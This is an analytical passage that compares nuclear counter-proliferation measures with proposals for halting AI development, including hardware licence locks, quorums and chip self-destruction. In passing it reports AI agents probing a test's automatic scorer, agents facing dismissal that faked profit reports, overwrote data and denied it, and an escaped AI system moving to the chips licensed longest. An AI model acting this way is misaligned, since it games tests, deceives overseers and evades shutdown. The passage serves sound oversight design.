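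David Albright, who had also studied Stuxnet, argued in May 2025 that any new deal should require Iran to destroy centrifuges instead of storing them. His institute estimated that Iran had more than 13,000 advanced centrifuges and could reinstall them quickly, according to Iran International. Even under limits like those of 2015, Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in 4.5 months.

The Stuxnet episode gives some support to this argument. If Iran had continued to replace about 1,000 centrifuges every six months, replacing 13,000 would have taken more than six years. This estimate is rough, because Iran may have been drawing on spares in 2010 and could have expanded its factories since. Iran might also have refused a deal that required it to destroy so much, and destroying the machines would not have erased the knowledge of how to build them.

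Inspection weakened after the deal began to fail, but it did not end. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the rules that gave inspectors wider access, and the IAEA could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges. Even so, inspectors had verified 432.9 kg (98%) of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% that the agency believes Iran had in June 2025.

### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. They also hit the Arak reactor, which was still under construction and held no nuclear material more than nine years after the concrete went in.

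Official estimates of the delay varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in early July that it was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching again within months. Nobody has been able to check these estimates from inside the plants.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes how inspectors lost access to Iran's nuclear sites. The agency stopped its checks when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. The United States and Israel attacked again from 28 February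 2026, damaging the entrance buildings at Natanz and a plant near Arak that makes heavy water for reactors. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power station in early June, but they had no access to Iran's other declared nuclear sites during the period covered by the report, including those not bombed in 2025.

The IAEA therefore cannot say how much enriched uranium Iran has, where it is, or how many centrifuges remain. Breakout time depends mainly on these facts, so it is now unknown. It could be long if Iran has no working centrifuges. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, written before the strikes, estimated that a few groups of advanced centrifuges could turn 60% enriched uranium into weapon-grade uranium within weeks.

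A secret or surviving plant could provide those centrifuges, and the obvious candidate is a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the IAEA about on 12 June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 60% before the war.

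*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. By then inspectors had been out of the bombed sites for 17 months. Iran says the attacks and continuing threats make normal inspections impossible. According to a September statement published by the UK government, no technical or safety reason now keeps inspectors away.

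Iran also contributed to this loss by restricting inspections from 2021, and the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations the day before the first attack. But within days of that attack, a monitoring system that could account for nearly all of the most dangerous uranium stopped working. In the earlier model, the chance of learning the truth was the same for every measure, but the Iranian case suggests that bombing can lower it sharply.

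### Osirak

Israel had bombed a nuclear site before, on 7 June 1981, when eight of its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The raid took less than two minutes, and many people still regard it as the model of a successful preventive strike. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it had delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Iraq had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991, and the inspections and sanctions that followed kept it from building one.

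The analyst Jeremy Tamsett made perhaps the best case for the raid, arguing that losing the reactor forced Iraq to give up plutonium and try to enrich uranium instead, which it had not mastered by 1991. Reiter's 2005 paper *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* replied that the reactor would have been a poor source of plutonium. Estimates of its potential output ranged from about 1 kg a year (the CIA) to 8 kg (Israel). Even the most sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kg, so collecting enough would have taken between eight months and five years.

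Iraq would also have had to make the plutonium unnoticed. Reiter cites an estimate that making enough for one weapon would have meant moving highly radioactive uranium rods in or out of the reactor pool some 1,200 times, with French technicians on site every day. If they had noticed, France could have cut off the fuel. The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021) describes declassified US documents that also suggest the Europeans building the reactor had already contained the danger.

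According to Reiter, Iraq's nuclear programme grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist whom the regime had imprisoned, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty on Jafar's advice. Inspectors could confirm that the reactor was in ruins, but the weapons work continued at sites they didn't know about.

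*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources and concludes that the raid started a secret weapons programme "that did not previously exist", but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Ten years later, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapon. The paper accepts part of Tamsett's argument about delay but reaches the opposite overall conclusion.

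The main open question is whether Iraq had a weapons programme before 1981. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but the source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi physicist whom others have accused of exaggeration and worse. In 1975, Saddam had also called the reactor purchase a step towards an "Arab atomic weapon". Iraq might therefore have eventually started a secret programme even if Israel had done nothing. Reiter accepts this possibility but thinks the raid brought the programme forward.

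It is also uncertain how close Iraq came to building a bomb. In 1990 Jafar expected Iraq's centrifuges to be ready by 1993 or 1994, and the scientists still had to solve several weapon design problems. The programme stopped because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* uses the raid to illustrate what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

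*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with little nuclear infrastructure may decide that rebuilding is too expensive. A country that can already produce its own bomb material can rebuild faster and has more reason to, so an attack may speed up its pursuit of a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer named Iran as an example of the second kind, 14 years before the 2025 strikes. It is too early to know whether the prediction was right, partly because inspectors cannot see what Iran is doing.

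### One large machine or thousands of small ones

| Measure | Restoration time | Breakout time | What inspectors could see | How the target responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, 2009–10 | About two to six months | Little change | Broken machines leaving and new ones arriving | Replaced the machines and built up its own cyber forces |
| Monitored storage, from 2016 | Probably months | Rose from about 3 months to 12, then fell below two weeks after Iran broke the limits | Nearly everything at declared sites until 2021, less until June 2025 | Complied until 2019, then went further than before |
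| Concrete at Arak, 2016 | Not rebuilt after nine years | Closed the plutonium route | The site, until May 2025 | Began rebuilding to a safer design |
| Strikes on Iran, from June 2025 | Unknown; early estimates ran from months to two years | Unknown | Nothing inside the bombed sites | Suspended cooperation |
| Osirak, 1981 | Never rebuilt | Disputed | The ruins, but not the new programme | Started or enlarged a secret programme |

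Monitored storage did the least damage and gave inspectors the most information, but either side could undo it, the United States by restoring sanctions and Iran by reinstalling its machines. Bombing was harder to reverse and did not need Iran's consent, which matters because a government whose rival refuses any agreement cannot choose storage. The comparison also makes storage look somewhat better than it is, since a country that agrees to seal its own machines is probably less determined than one that has to be bombed.

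Destruction caused the longest setbacks when it hit one large machine that few suppliers could replace. France declined to rebuild Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iran still had not finished its Arak reactor nine years after filling the core vessel with concrete. Arak's delay was partly voluntary, however, because Iran had agreed to wait for a new design. Losing Osirak did not end Iraq's attempt to build a bomb and may have intensified it. Centrifuges were much easier to replace, because Iran had thousands, made its own and had planned for breakages.

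An AI data centre resembles Natanz more than Osirak, because it contains thousands of similar machines and can keep working after losing some of them. Sabotage that destroyed a tenth of an AI project's chips might achieve as little as Stuxnet did. Bombing could destroy all the chips at once, unless the owner had moved them. Chips fit in trucks, so an owner who feared a strike could spread them over several sites, as Iraq did with its nuclear facilities after 1981.

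Replacing chips may be harder than replacing centrifuges. Iran built its centrifuges under sanctions, whereas the most advanced chips come from a supply chain in a few allied countries. A state that imports all its chips resembles Iraq after France refused to rebuild its reactor. China makes AI chips of its own, so its position is more like Iran's.

Chips also become outdated much faster than centrifuges. Two years after the 2015 deal took effect, the centrifuges in storage could still have restored Iran's old breakout time. If a country's stock of AI chips would otherwise have tripled every year, chips locked away for two years would make up only a ninth of the stock it would have had by then. Stored chips are therefore less of a threat if a treaty collapses, provided the country could not add new chips in the meantime. But the old chips could still train any model they could have trained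 before, and better training methods would let them do more. Those methods are the equivalent of what Iran learned about centrifuges, and locking up the hardware would not stop researchers from improving them.

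## An international halt with the chips kept intact

Iran put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage under a deal with the countries that feared them. No such deal exists for AI chips, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, have drafted one. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which might take decades. They accept that neither government is worried enough to sign yet, but they think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

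The draft would ban training runs that take more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in August 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times as many. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep running existing models. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because developers could otherwise keep building stronger models within the limit.

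To enforce this, countries would gather most of their AI chips into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The rule would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10^24 operations. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. The draft gives countries 120 days to finish. This looks optimistic, since the draft also allows two years to find all the clusters of fewer than 100 chips.

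If sanctions and diplomacy failed to stop a violator, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb them. Members that did so would have to state publicly what would make them stop, and other members would promise not to retaliate. MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage, leaves open some questions that these rules would settle in advance, but only among countries that had signed.

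### What would happen to the chips

| Situation | What the draft requires | Whether anyone could use the chips again |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can tell what the chips are doing | The chips keep running permitted work | They never stop |
| Inspectors cannot tell | The owner switches the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off | Yes, once inspection methods improve |
| The chips are broken or surplus | They count as working chips until officials certify their destruction | No, once destroyed |
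| A country leaves the agreement | It hands over its clusters or makes them permanently unusable | Only if it hands them over |
| A country breaks the agreement | It may have to give up its chips, and other members may seize, disable or destroy them | Depends on the measure |

The draft therefore ranks monitored use above storage, and storage above destruction. Scher and colleagues considered destroying every AI chip. A country without chips or chip factories might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, which would give others far longer to intervene. But they were not convinced that the extra time justified losing the use of the chips, because they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them.

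The case for letting the chips run depends on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models would do little to speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, and unreleased ones have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors have to check what it is working on as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues warn that this might become impossible as models improve, in which case owners would have to switch the chips off.

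An AI chip also typically has a life of only a few years, so hardly any of today's chips would be worth restarting after a halt of decades. Keeping them therefore has a large option value only if the halt might end soon. In a longer halt, most of the benefit comes from the work the chips do in the meantime, which they can't do while switched off.

### Keeping the ability to stop

A government can prepare for a halt without starting or committing to one. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes". The government would give up a little now to be able to restrain AI development later, if stronger evidence showed that safety required it.

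Carlsmith also considers the harm a pause could do by delaying superintelligence. About 0.75% of people die each year, and safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. The risk of some other catastrophe ending humanity's prospects is put at 0.1% a year. If superintelligence removed both risks, a year's delay would have to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a pause to meet that threshold quite easily, but is less sure about a pause lasting decades.

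Governments could lose this option without deciding to give it up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible, such as a government's refusal to admit inspectors. Six are difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including further improvements in training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

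Such a model would be hard to contain, since running it takes far fewer chips than training it. Normal training also leaves many copies of the weights on different machines, and no known method would let a developer prove to a foreign government that it had deleted them all.

Preserving the option to stop AI development can conflict with preserving the option to restart it. Selling more chips to more countries makes a halt harder to impose but makes development easier to resume afterwards. Barnett's proposals protect the option to stop. Governments would track existing chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centres, keep chipmaking equipment in a few countries and develop better ways to monitor chips. Barnett expects the costs today to be relatively small, but sellers may disagree, as the dispute over location checks in exported chips shows.

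### Whether the evidence would come in time

Quasi-option value is a reason to wait for better evidence, but only if the evidence arrives while officials can still act on it. MIRI's researchers doubt it would arrive in time. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous abilities, so a government waiting for a clear sign might see one only after a developer had trained the dangerous model. Barnett adds that there are no clear points of no return, and officials might recognise one only after passing it.

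As a rough example, suppose the danger has a 20% chance of being real and would then do 1,000 units of harm, while a halt would do 100. If officials wait a year, they will learn whether the danger is real, but by then they may be unable to control it. Waiting is better than halting now only if the chance of a real danger getting beyond their control in that year is below 44%. If the possible harm is 10,000 units, that chance must be below 4%.

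Suppose officials can lift the halt after a year if the alarm proves false, so the loss in that case is only 10. The average loss from halting now is then 28. Waiting is better only if the chance of acting too late is below about 4.4%, or 0.4% with the larger harm. Officials therefore need less evidence to justify a halt that keeps the chips intact than one that destroys them, just as they need less evidence to justify a lock than a strike.

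That reasoning holds only if officials would lift the halt. It also doesn't help much in deciding when to begin, because the lack of a visible point of no return is an equally good reason to act in any year. Barnett's own recommendations don't go as far as a halt, which makes them easier to defend on present evidence.

### A head start for cheats

Any government that decides to break the agreement would also have intact chips ready to use. By the figures Scher and colleagues use, 100,000 H100s could reach the banned 10^24 operations in less than three hours, and a run 100 times as large would take about 12 days. By comparison, Iran would probably have needed months to reinstall its stored centrifuges.

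The draft's procedures for settling disputes would be slow by comparison. A country accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In five days, those 100,000 chips could carry out 43 times the permitted number of operations. Every member of the ruling council would have to consent to a special inspection of a suspected site. The only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Inspectors already stationed at a declared site would notice cheating sooner, and members could act at once in an emergency, but members might still have only days to decide whether to bomb a nuclear power.

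Carlsmith suggests that members could deliberately build approved data centres where others could attack them if the agreement broke down. The halt would then mean locking first and striking later, and it would have the same weakness, since the lock must hold until the strike.

Destroying the monitored chips would remove the head start but make hidden chips more valuable. Suppose two countries each have a million monitored chips and one has hidden another 20,000, about 2% of its stock. If both destroy their monitored chips, the country that hid chips still has 20,000 and the other has none.

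Better training methods would help anyone cheating on the halt, too. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. Research would probably slow during a pause, but research is much harder to detect than a data centre.

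Barnett cites a wider range of estimates, from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If progress continued at the lower rate, a run of 10^22 operations about four years from now would achieve as much as one of 10^24 does today. At the higher rate, this would take just over a year. A cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, can complete a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. Carlsmith therefore considers a pause of a few years much more feasible than one of decades.

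### How a halt might end

Under the draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, so either could prolong the halt indefinitely. Another obstacle, according to Carlsmith, is that a developer wanting to continue would have to show that its next model was safe, and the evidence might reveal its most valuable secrets to inspectors from a rival country. If its government refused to share them, the halt could become permanent in practice, even though the chips still worked.

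If chipmakers keep producing during the halt, it could also create a compute overhang. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. Hardware and methods would keep improving during the pause, and developers would then apply several years of improvements at once. AI might advance explosively in a world that had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. The list also includes secret cheating, a shift of AI work to the military, and a short moratorium that becomes a permanent ban. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to try another.

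In many of the cases Bostrom models, the best plan is to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it, so that researchers can study the actual system. His models consider only people alive today, who might gain very long lives from superintelligence. If it raised their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, releasing it immediately would lengthen their lives on average unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. A pause can still be better than immediate release because safety work can lower that chance.

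In one version, researchers keep testing the system, and the release date depends on the results. The system is usually released within a year or two if the results are good, and later if they are bad. Such a plan needs a pause that officials can shorten or extend as they learn. Carlsmith objects that leaving out future generations would be a glaring moral omission, and thinks counting them favours a pause of at least a few years.

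Growth in computing during a pause can also be useful. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing among customers, safety research and making its models more capable. The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to the first AI that beats top experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and computing quadruples every year. A developer that first spent a year on safety research could then make the same progress in 18 months with an eighth of its computing instead of half. The computing this frees could go to more safety research.

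In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control. The slower plan lowers this to 8%, even if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. The 75% comes from a forecasting group's judgement, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can both keep the monthly risk below about 1% and finish within a year of the full-speed date. The model represents rivals only as that fixed deadline.

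The result also requires a regulator that can control how fast development resumes. The table below applies Gan's equations to a developer that pauses for a year. It assumes, as in one of Gan's illustrations, that quadrupling the computing used for research doubles research speed.

| Computing during the pause | Share used for stronger models afterwards | Time to finish after the pause | Total delay |
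|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | One half | 18 months | 12 months |
| Quadruples | One half | About 11 months | About 5 months |
| Quadruples | One eighth | 18 months | 12 months |

A developer that resumes with its usual share advances faster than it would have without the pause, making up more than half of the lost year. Bostrom worries about this overhang. The same extra computing helps in Gan's plan because the regulator limits how much of it goes into stronger models.

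Destroying the existing chips would do little to prevent an overhang. If a country's stock would otherwise triple every year, destroying all of it at the start of a two-year halt would reduce its stock at the end by only a ninth. Limiting new production would do much more, and MIRI's draft would let the council do that.

### Binding later governments

The theory of quasi-option value assumes that the person making the second decision wants the same things as the person who made the first. But a president who locks up chips until AI is safe may be followed by one who wants to win the AI race. The limits on Iran's centrifuges began to fail after a new US president left the deal. Destruction is a stronger commitment because a later government cannot switch ruined chips back on.

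Suppose the chips will be worth 100 once it is safe to restart them, but a later government may restart them too early and cause an expected harm of 1,000. Keeping the chips is better than destroying them only if the chance of an early restart is below about 9%. If the harm is 10,000, that limit falls to about 1%. These limits assume that the later government could not replace destroyed chips, so the commitment would have to cover the factories too.

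Limits on how fast the chips can restart could achieve much of this without destroying anything. If they gave other countries enough time to prevent three-quarters of the harm, keeping the chips would be better than destroying them as long as the chance of an early restart was below 29%, or below about 4% with the larger harm. Scher and colleagues mention several measures that could do this. Slow network cables would let chips run existing models but not train large new ones, so anyone cheating would have to rewire the site before training. Licences for new chips could require approval from several countries, which could stop renewing them if a member left the agreement. Countries could also keep important data centres on the territory of a third country.

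A limit binds a later government only if someone else controls the limit. A government that passes a law like Gan's one-eighth rule can also repeal it. MIRI's draft would require a departing country to give a year's notice and to hand over or disable its chips, but a government determined to restart could ignore these requirements. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

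Shared licences would be harder to ignore, but in 2025 they expected sufficiently secure chip controls to take another two to five years to develop. They also suggest that the United States and China could install kill switches in each other's data centres that would permanently disable the chips. A false alarm could trigger these switches and destroy the chips that the halt was meant to preserve.

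## What the cases imply for hardware design

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Restoration time | Restoration cost | Failure rate | Side effects | What officials can learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence-gated chips (proposed) | Minutes to days | Low unless keys are lost | Unknown | Idle chips; possible permanent lock | A great deal, if logs survive |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 19 days | A new safeguard and lost business | Low while only Anthropic ran them | Every customer lost access | Whether the new safeguard worked |
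| Power cut to a data centre | Hours to months, depending on checks | Low, plus lost work | High | Other tenants and neighbours lose power | Less, because logs may be damaged |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Unknown | Very high | High | Payments and medical services stop | Little |
| Stuxnet | Two to six months | About 1,000 centrifuges | High | Iran built up its cyber forces | Numbers of machines replaced |
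| Iran's monitored storage | Probably months | Low | Low until 2019, then high | Iran could resume enrichment | Nearly everything at declared sites |
| Osirak raid | Never rebuilt | A new reactor | Unknown | A larger secret programme | Only that the reactor was in ruins |
| Strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Iran shut inspectors out | Nothing inside the bombed sites |
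| Strikes on Amazon's data centres | More than six months | Unknown | Unknown; no AI project was the known target | Lost data; banks and apps offline | Little |
| International halt with chips in storage (proposed) | Hours to days | Low, but chips become outdated | Unknown | Lost AI services | A great deal, with inspectors on site |

The fastest recoveries needed only someone's permission, while the slow ones needed new machines, but permission can also take time. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It could have switched them back on at any moment, but full access returned only on 1 July, after the company trained a filter to block the weakness officials had pointed to.

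Officials learned most in the cases where the target cooperated, so the measures used in those cases would be hard to use against a rival. None of the cases tested a lock built into chips, so nobody knows how often one would fail.

The earlier model shows which improvements to a lock matter most. If the threat has a 20% chance of being real and the compute is worth 100, cutting the lock's failure rate by one percentage point reduces the expected loss by 2 when the possible harm (H) is 1,000, and by 20 when it is 10,000. Raising the chance of learning the truth in time by ten points reduces it by 8 in both cases. Designers should therefore work on both if they fear a moderate harm, and concentrate on the failure rate if they fear a very large one.

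### Making the lock harder to escape

A hardware lock can't stop a threat that runs on chips without one. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add security hardware to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If the work began at the end of 2026, older chips would stop being useful for that development between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

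Adding security hardware to existing machines would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to replace is the network card, which carries data between servers. Data-centre owners can swap it without redesigning the AI chip, and Amazon already uses its own network card. They think an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a working system, and that enclosures that reveal tampering could be ready in one to three years.

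Several independent locks would also lower the failure rate. Two locks that each fail 20% of the time, for unrelated reasons, would both fail only 4% of the time. If there were a 5% chance of something that defeats both, such as a dishonest insider, they would both fail about 7.4% of the time. Even then, if H is 10,000, the second lock lowers the expected cost from 430 to about 177, well below the 260 for destruction.

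Two locks on the same chip probably share more weaknesses than a lock on the chip and a switch on the site's network. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's software, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. In a survey of 40 AI laws, standards and company policies, Perez found only seven with binding requirements on stopping AI, and none that covered the servers, chips or power supply.

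The locks also need protection from attack. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that could reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. If one computer controlled both the chip licences and the network switch, a similar attack could disable both.

Each extra mechanism costs money. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable increase in a data centre's costs at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it and 20% with high-level support.

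### Learning while the chips are locked

It can take weeks to understand an AI incident. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face break-in described models looking for the answers to a test. According to Perez, reports published five weeks later replaced that account. About 1,200 AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Investigators could not have established this without records of what the agents had done and written.

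Perez warns that cutting the power may destroy or corrupt such records. A lock should therefore stop the AI chips but leave the storage and the computers that manage the site running. Petrie and Aarne recommend a security processor with enough permanent memory for months of logs. Petrie suggests that the security blocks on a chip could eventually keep a shared, hard-to-alter record of the computations they had allowed.

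The AI system must not be able to change the logs either. In one experiment Perez cites, AI agents facing dismissal from a financial job faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied it.

Investigators may also need to run the suspect model, which a complete lock would prevent. Petrie mentions licences that would allow only a particular model or task. Investigators could use such a licence to run a single copy on a few isolated chips while the rest of the site stayed locked. Owners might resist detailed logging because it could expose trade secrets. One compromise would be to encrypt the logs, keep them on site and let investigators open them only while a shutdown order is in force.

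### Getting the chips back

Unlocking a large site could take hours. Suppose it has 100,000 chips with 1,000 security blocks each. If the power has been off, every block needs a new licence, so the authoriser must sign 100 million of them. This would take nearly three hours at 10,000 signatures a second, which is almost nine times the rate needed to renew daily licences for the site. A system built only for routine renewals could take a whole day.

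Regular drills would reveal such problems. Officials could lock 1% of a site's chips and then restore them. If stopping the whole site costs 10, each drill costs 0.1, and ten annual drills cost 1. When H is 1,000, the drills save more than they cost in a single emergency if they lower the failure rate by half a percentage point.

Other industries already prepare for emergency stops. US rules require chemical plants to maintain and test their emergency shutdown systems. Perez also describes a February 2026 case in which a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a Boston-area station. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, and the man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One case can't prove that the campaign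 worked, but the first accident shows that people may not use a working stop switch in an emergency.

Owners also need protection against lost keys and broken cryptography. Petrie and Aarne suggest backup keys, post-quantum signatures, and updates that can change who approves later updates. Designers could also require every update to carry signatures from two unrelated algorithms. If researchers broke one algorithm, the other would still prevent forgery while the authoriser replaced the broken one. If the authoriser lost one key, the chips could no longer accept updates, but they could keep working under their existing rules.

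### How long a licence should last

Shorter licences stop a threat sooner, but they also stop harmless chips sooner if communications fail. Suppose licences last T days and expire at evenly spread times. If officials refuse all renewals, the share of chips still running falls steadily from 100% to zero over T days. The average chip runs for another T/2 days, which is 12 hours with daily licences and 15 days with 30-day licences.

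This average is a reasonable guide for a large training run, which needs many chips at once. But an escaped AI system may need only a few dozen, and it could move to the chips whose licences expire last. On a site with 10,000 chips and 30-day licences, the last 50 chips would all stay licensed until 3.6 hours before the end of the 30 days. For a small system, the delay is therefore close to T rather than T/2.

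The table shows what would happen if a three-day communications failure prevented all renewals.

| Licence length | Average delay in stopping a chip | Longest delay | Average time each chip is idle because of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 day | 2.5 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 7 days | 15 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 3.6 hours |
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days | 1.2 hours |

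The best length depends on how often each problem occurs. Suppose there are n emergencies and m communications failures a year, and each failure lasts L days. Let a be the expected harm from each day of delay in an emergency, and c the loss from each day that the chips stand idle. As long as a licence lasts at least as long as a failure, the expected loss each year is

naT/2 + mcL²/(2T).

The first term rises with T and the second falls. The total is lowest when

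T = L × √(mc/na).

For example, suppose there is one three-day failure a year and one emergency every ten years. Each day of delay adds one percentage point to the lock's failure rate, and each idle day costs 2. If H is 1,000, then a is 2 and the best licence lasts about 9.5 days. If H is 10,000, then a is 20 and the best licence lasts three days. These inputs are invented, but moderate errors in them don't change the best length much because it depends on a square root. If emergencies were four times as common, the best length would only halve.

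Petrie and colleagues would let the authorities adjust the interval between compulsory updates as circumstances changed. The authorities could adjust the length of licences in the same way, but licences already issued would remain valid until they expired. A switch from 30-day to daily licences would therefore take 30 days to reach every chip, so officials would have to make it at the first signs of danger.

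Frequent renewals are especially inconvenient for data centres that stay off outside networks. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a device that lets licences in but prevents data from leaving by the same route. This would work for chips that check a licence against a clock or a serial number, but not for Petrie's security blocks, which have to send out a new random number before each renewal.

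### Who can withhold a licence

A quorum is the number of authorisers that must agree before a licence is valid. If a licence needs k signatures out of n, n − k + 1 refusals are enough to stop the chips. If two of three authorisers must sign, it takes two refusals to stop them. If all three must sign, any one authoriser can shut down every site.

The first rule makes misuse harder and the second allows a faster emergency response. A chip with a secure clock could combine them. It would normally need all three signatures to run, but would accept two once it had been locked for 72 hours. A single government could then stop the chips at once, but would need another's support to keep them off for more than three days. Losing one key would also stop the chips for only three days. The rules would have to limit how often one government could refuse to sign, or that government could keep repeating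 the three-day shutdown.

The internet's domain name system, which turns web addresses into numbers computers use, already relies on a quorum. Staff can use the main key that protects it only if at least three of seven outside keyholders take part. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a signing ceremony by a few days. The system kept working because the keyholders sign about three months of material in advance. Licences should similarly last longer than any likely delay in gathering signatures.

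Petrie and Aarne would require different majorities for different decisions. Replacing the whole rule system might require a supermajority, while changing a number within an agreed range might require fewer signatures. Shutting down one suspect site could also require fewer signatures than shutting down all of them.

Authorisers also need a duty to reply. Perez describes how security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together voluntarily against Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in 2008. One participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". With licences, an authoriser's failure to reply would have the same effect as a refusal, so a treaty would need deadlines and substitute authorisers.

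Owners should know why their chips have stopped. In 2013, passengers on a London Underground train pulled the alarm when smoke filled their carriage. The alarm worked as designed, but the passengers saw no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. An owner who couldn't tell a refusal from a lost message might similarly try to break the lock. The authoriser should therefore send a signed refusal that gives the reason, the published rule it relies on and the date of the next review.

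### Chips that destroy themselves

A chip that destroys itself when someone tampers with it makes the lock stronger but less reversible. Suppose self-destruction would cut the lock's failure rate from 20% to 15%. This would reduce the expected harm per alarm by 10 if H is 1,000 and by 100 if H is 10,000. But after a false alarm, a faulty sensor or an impatient owner might trigger the mechanism and destroy compute worth 100. Since 80% of alarms in the example are false, self-destruction is worthwhile at an H of 1,000 only if a false alarm has less than a 12.5% chance of causing this loss. At an H of 10,000, it is worthwhile even if every false alarm does.

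Accidents between emergencies could change that result. If faulty sensors destroyed 0.1% of the chips at 100 sites every year, the loss over ten years would be 100. If one emergency occurred in that time, that loss would cancel the whole benefit, even with H at 10,000.

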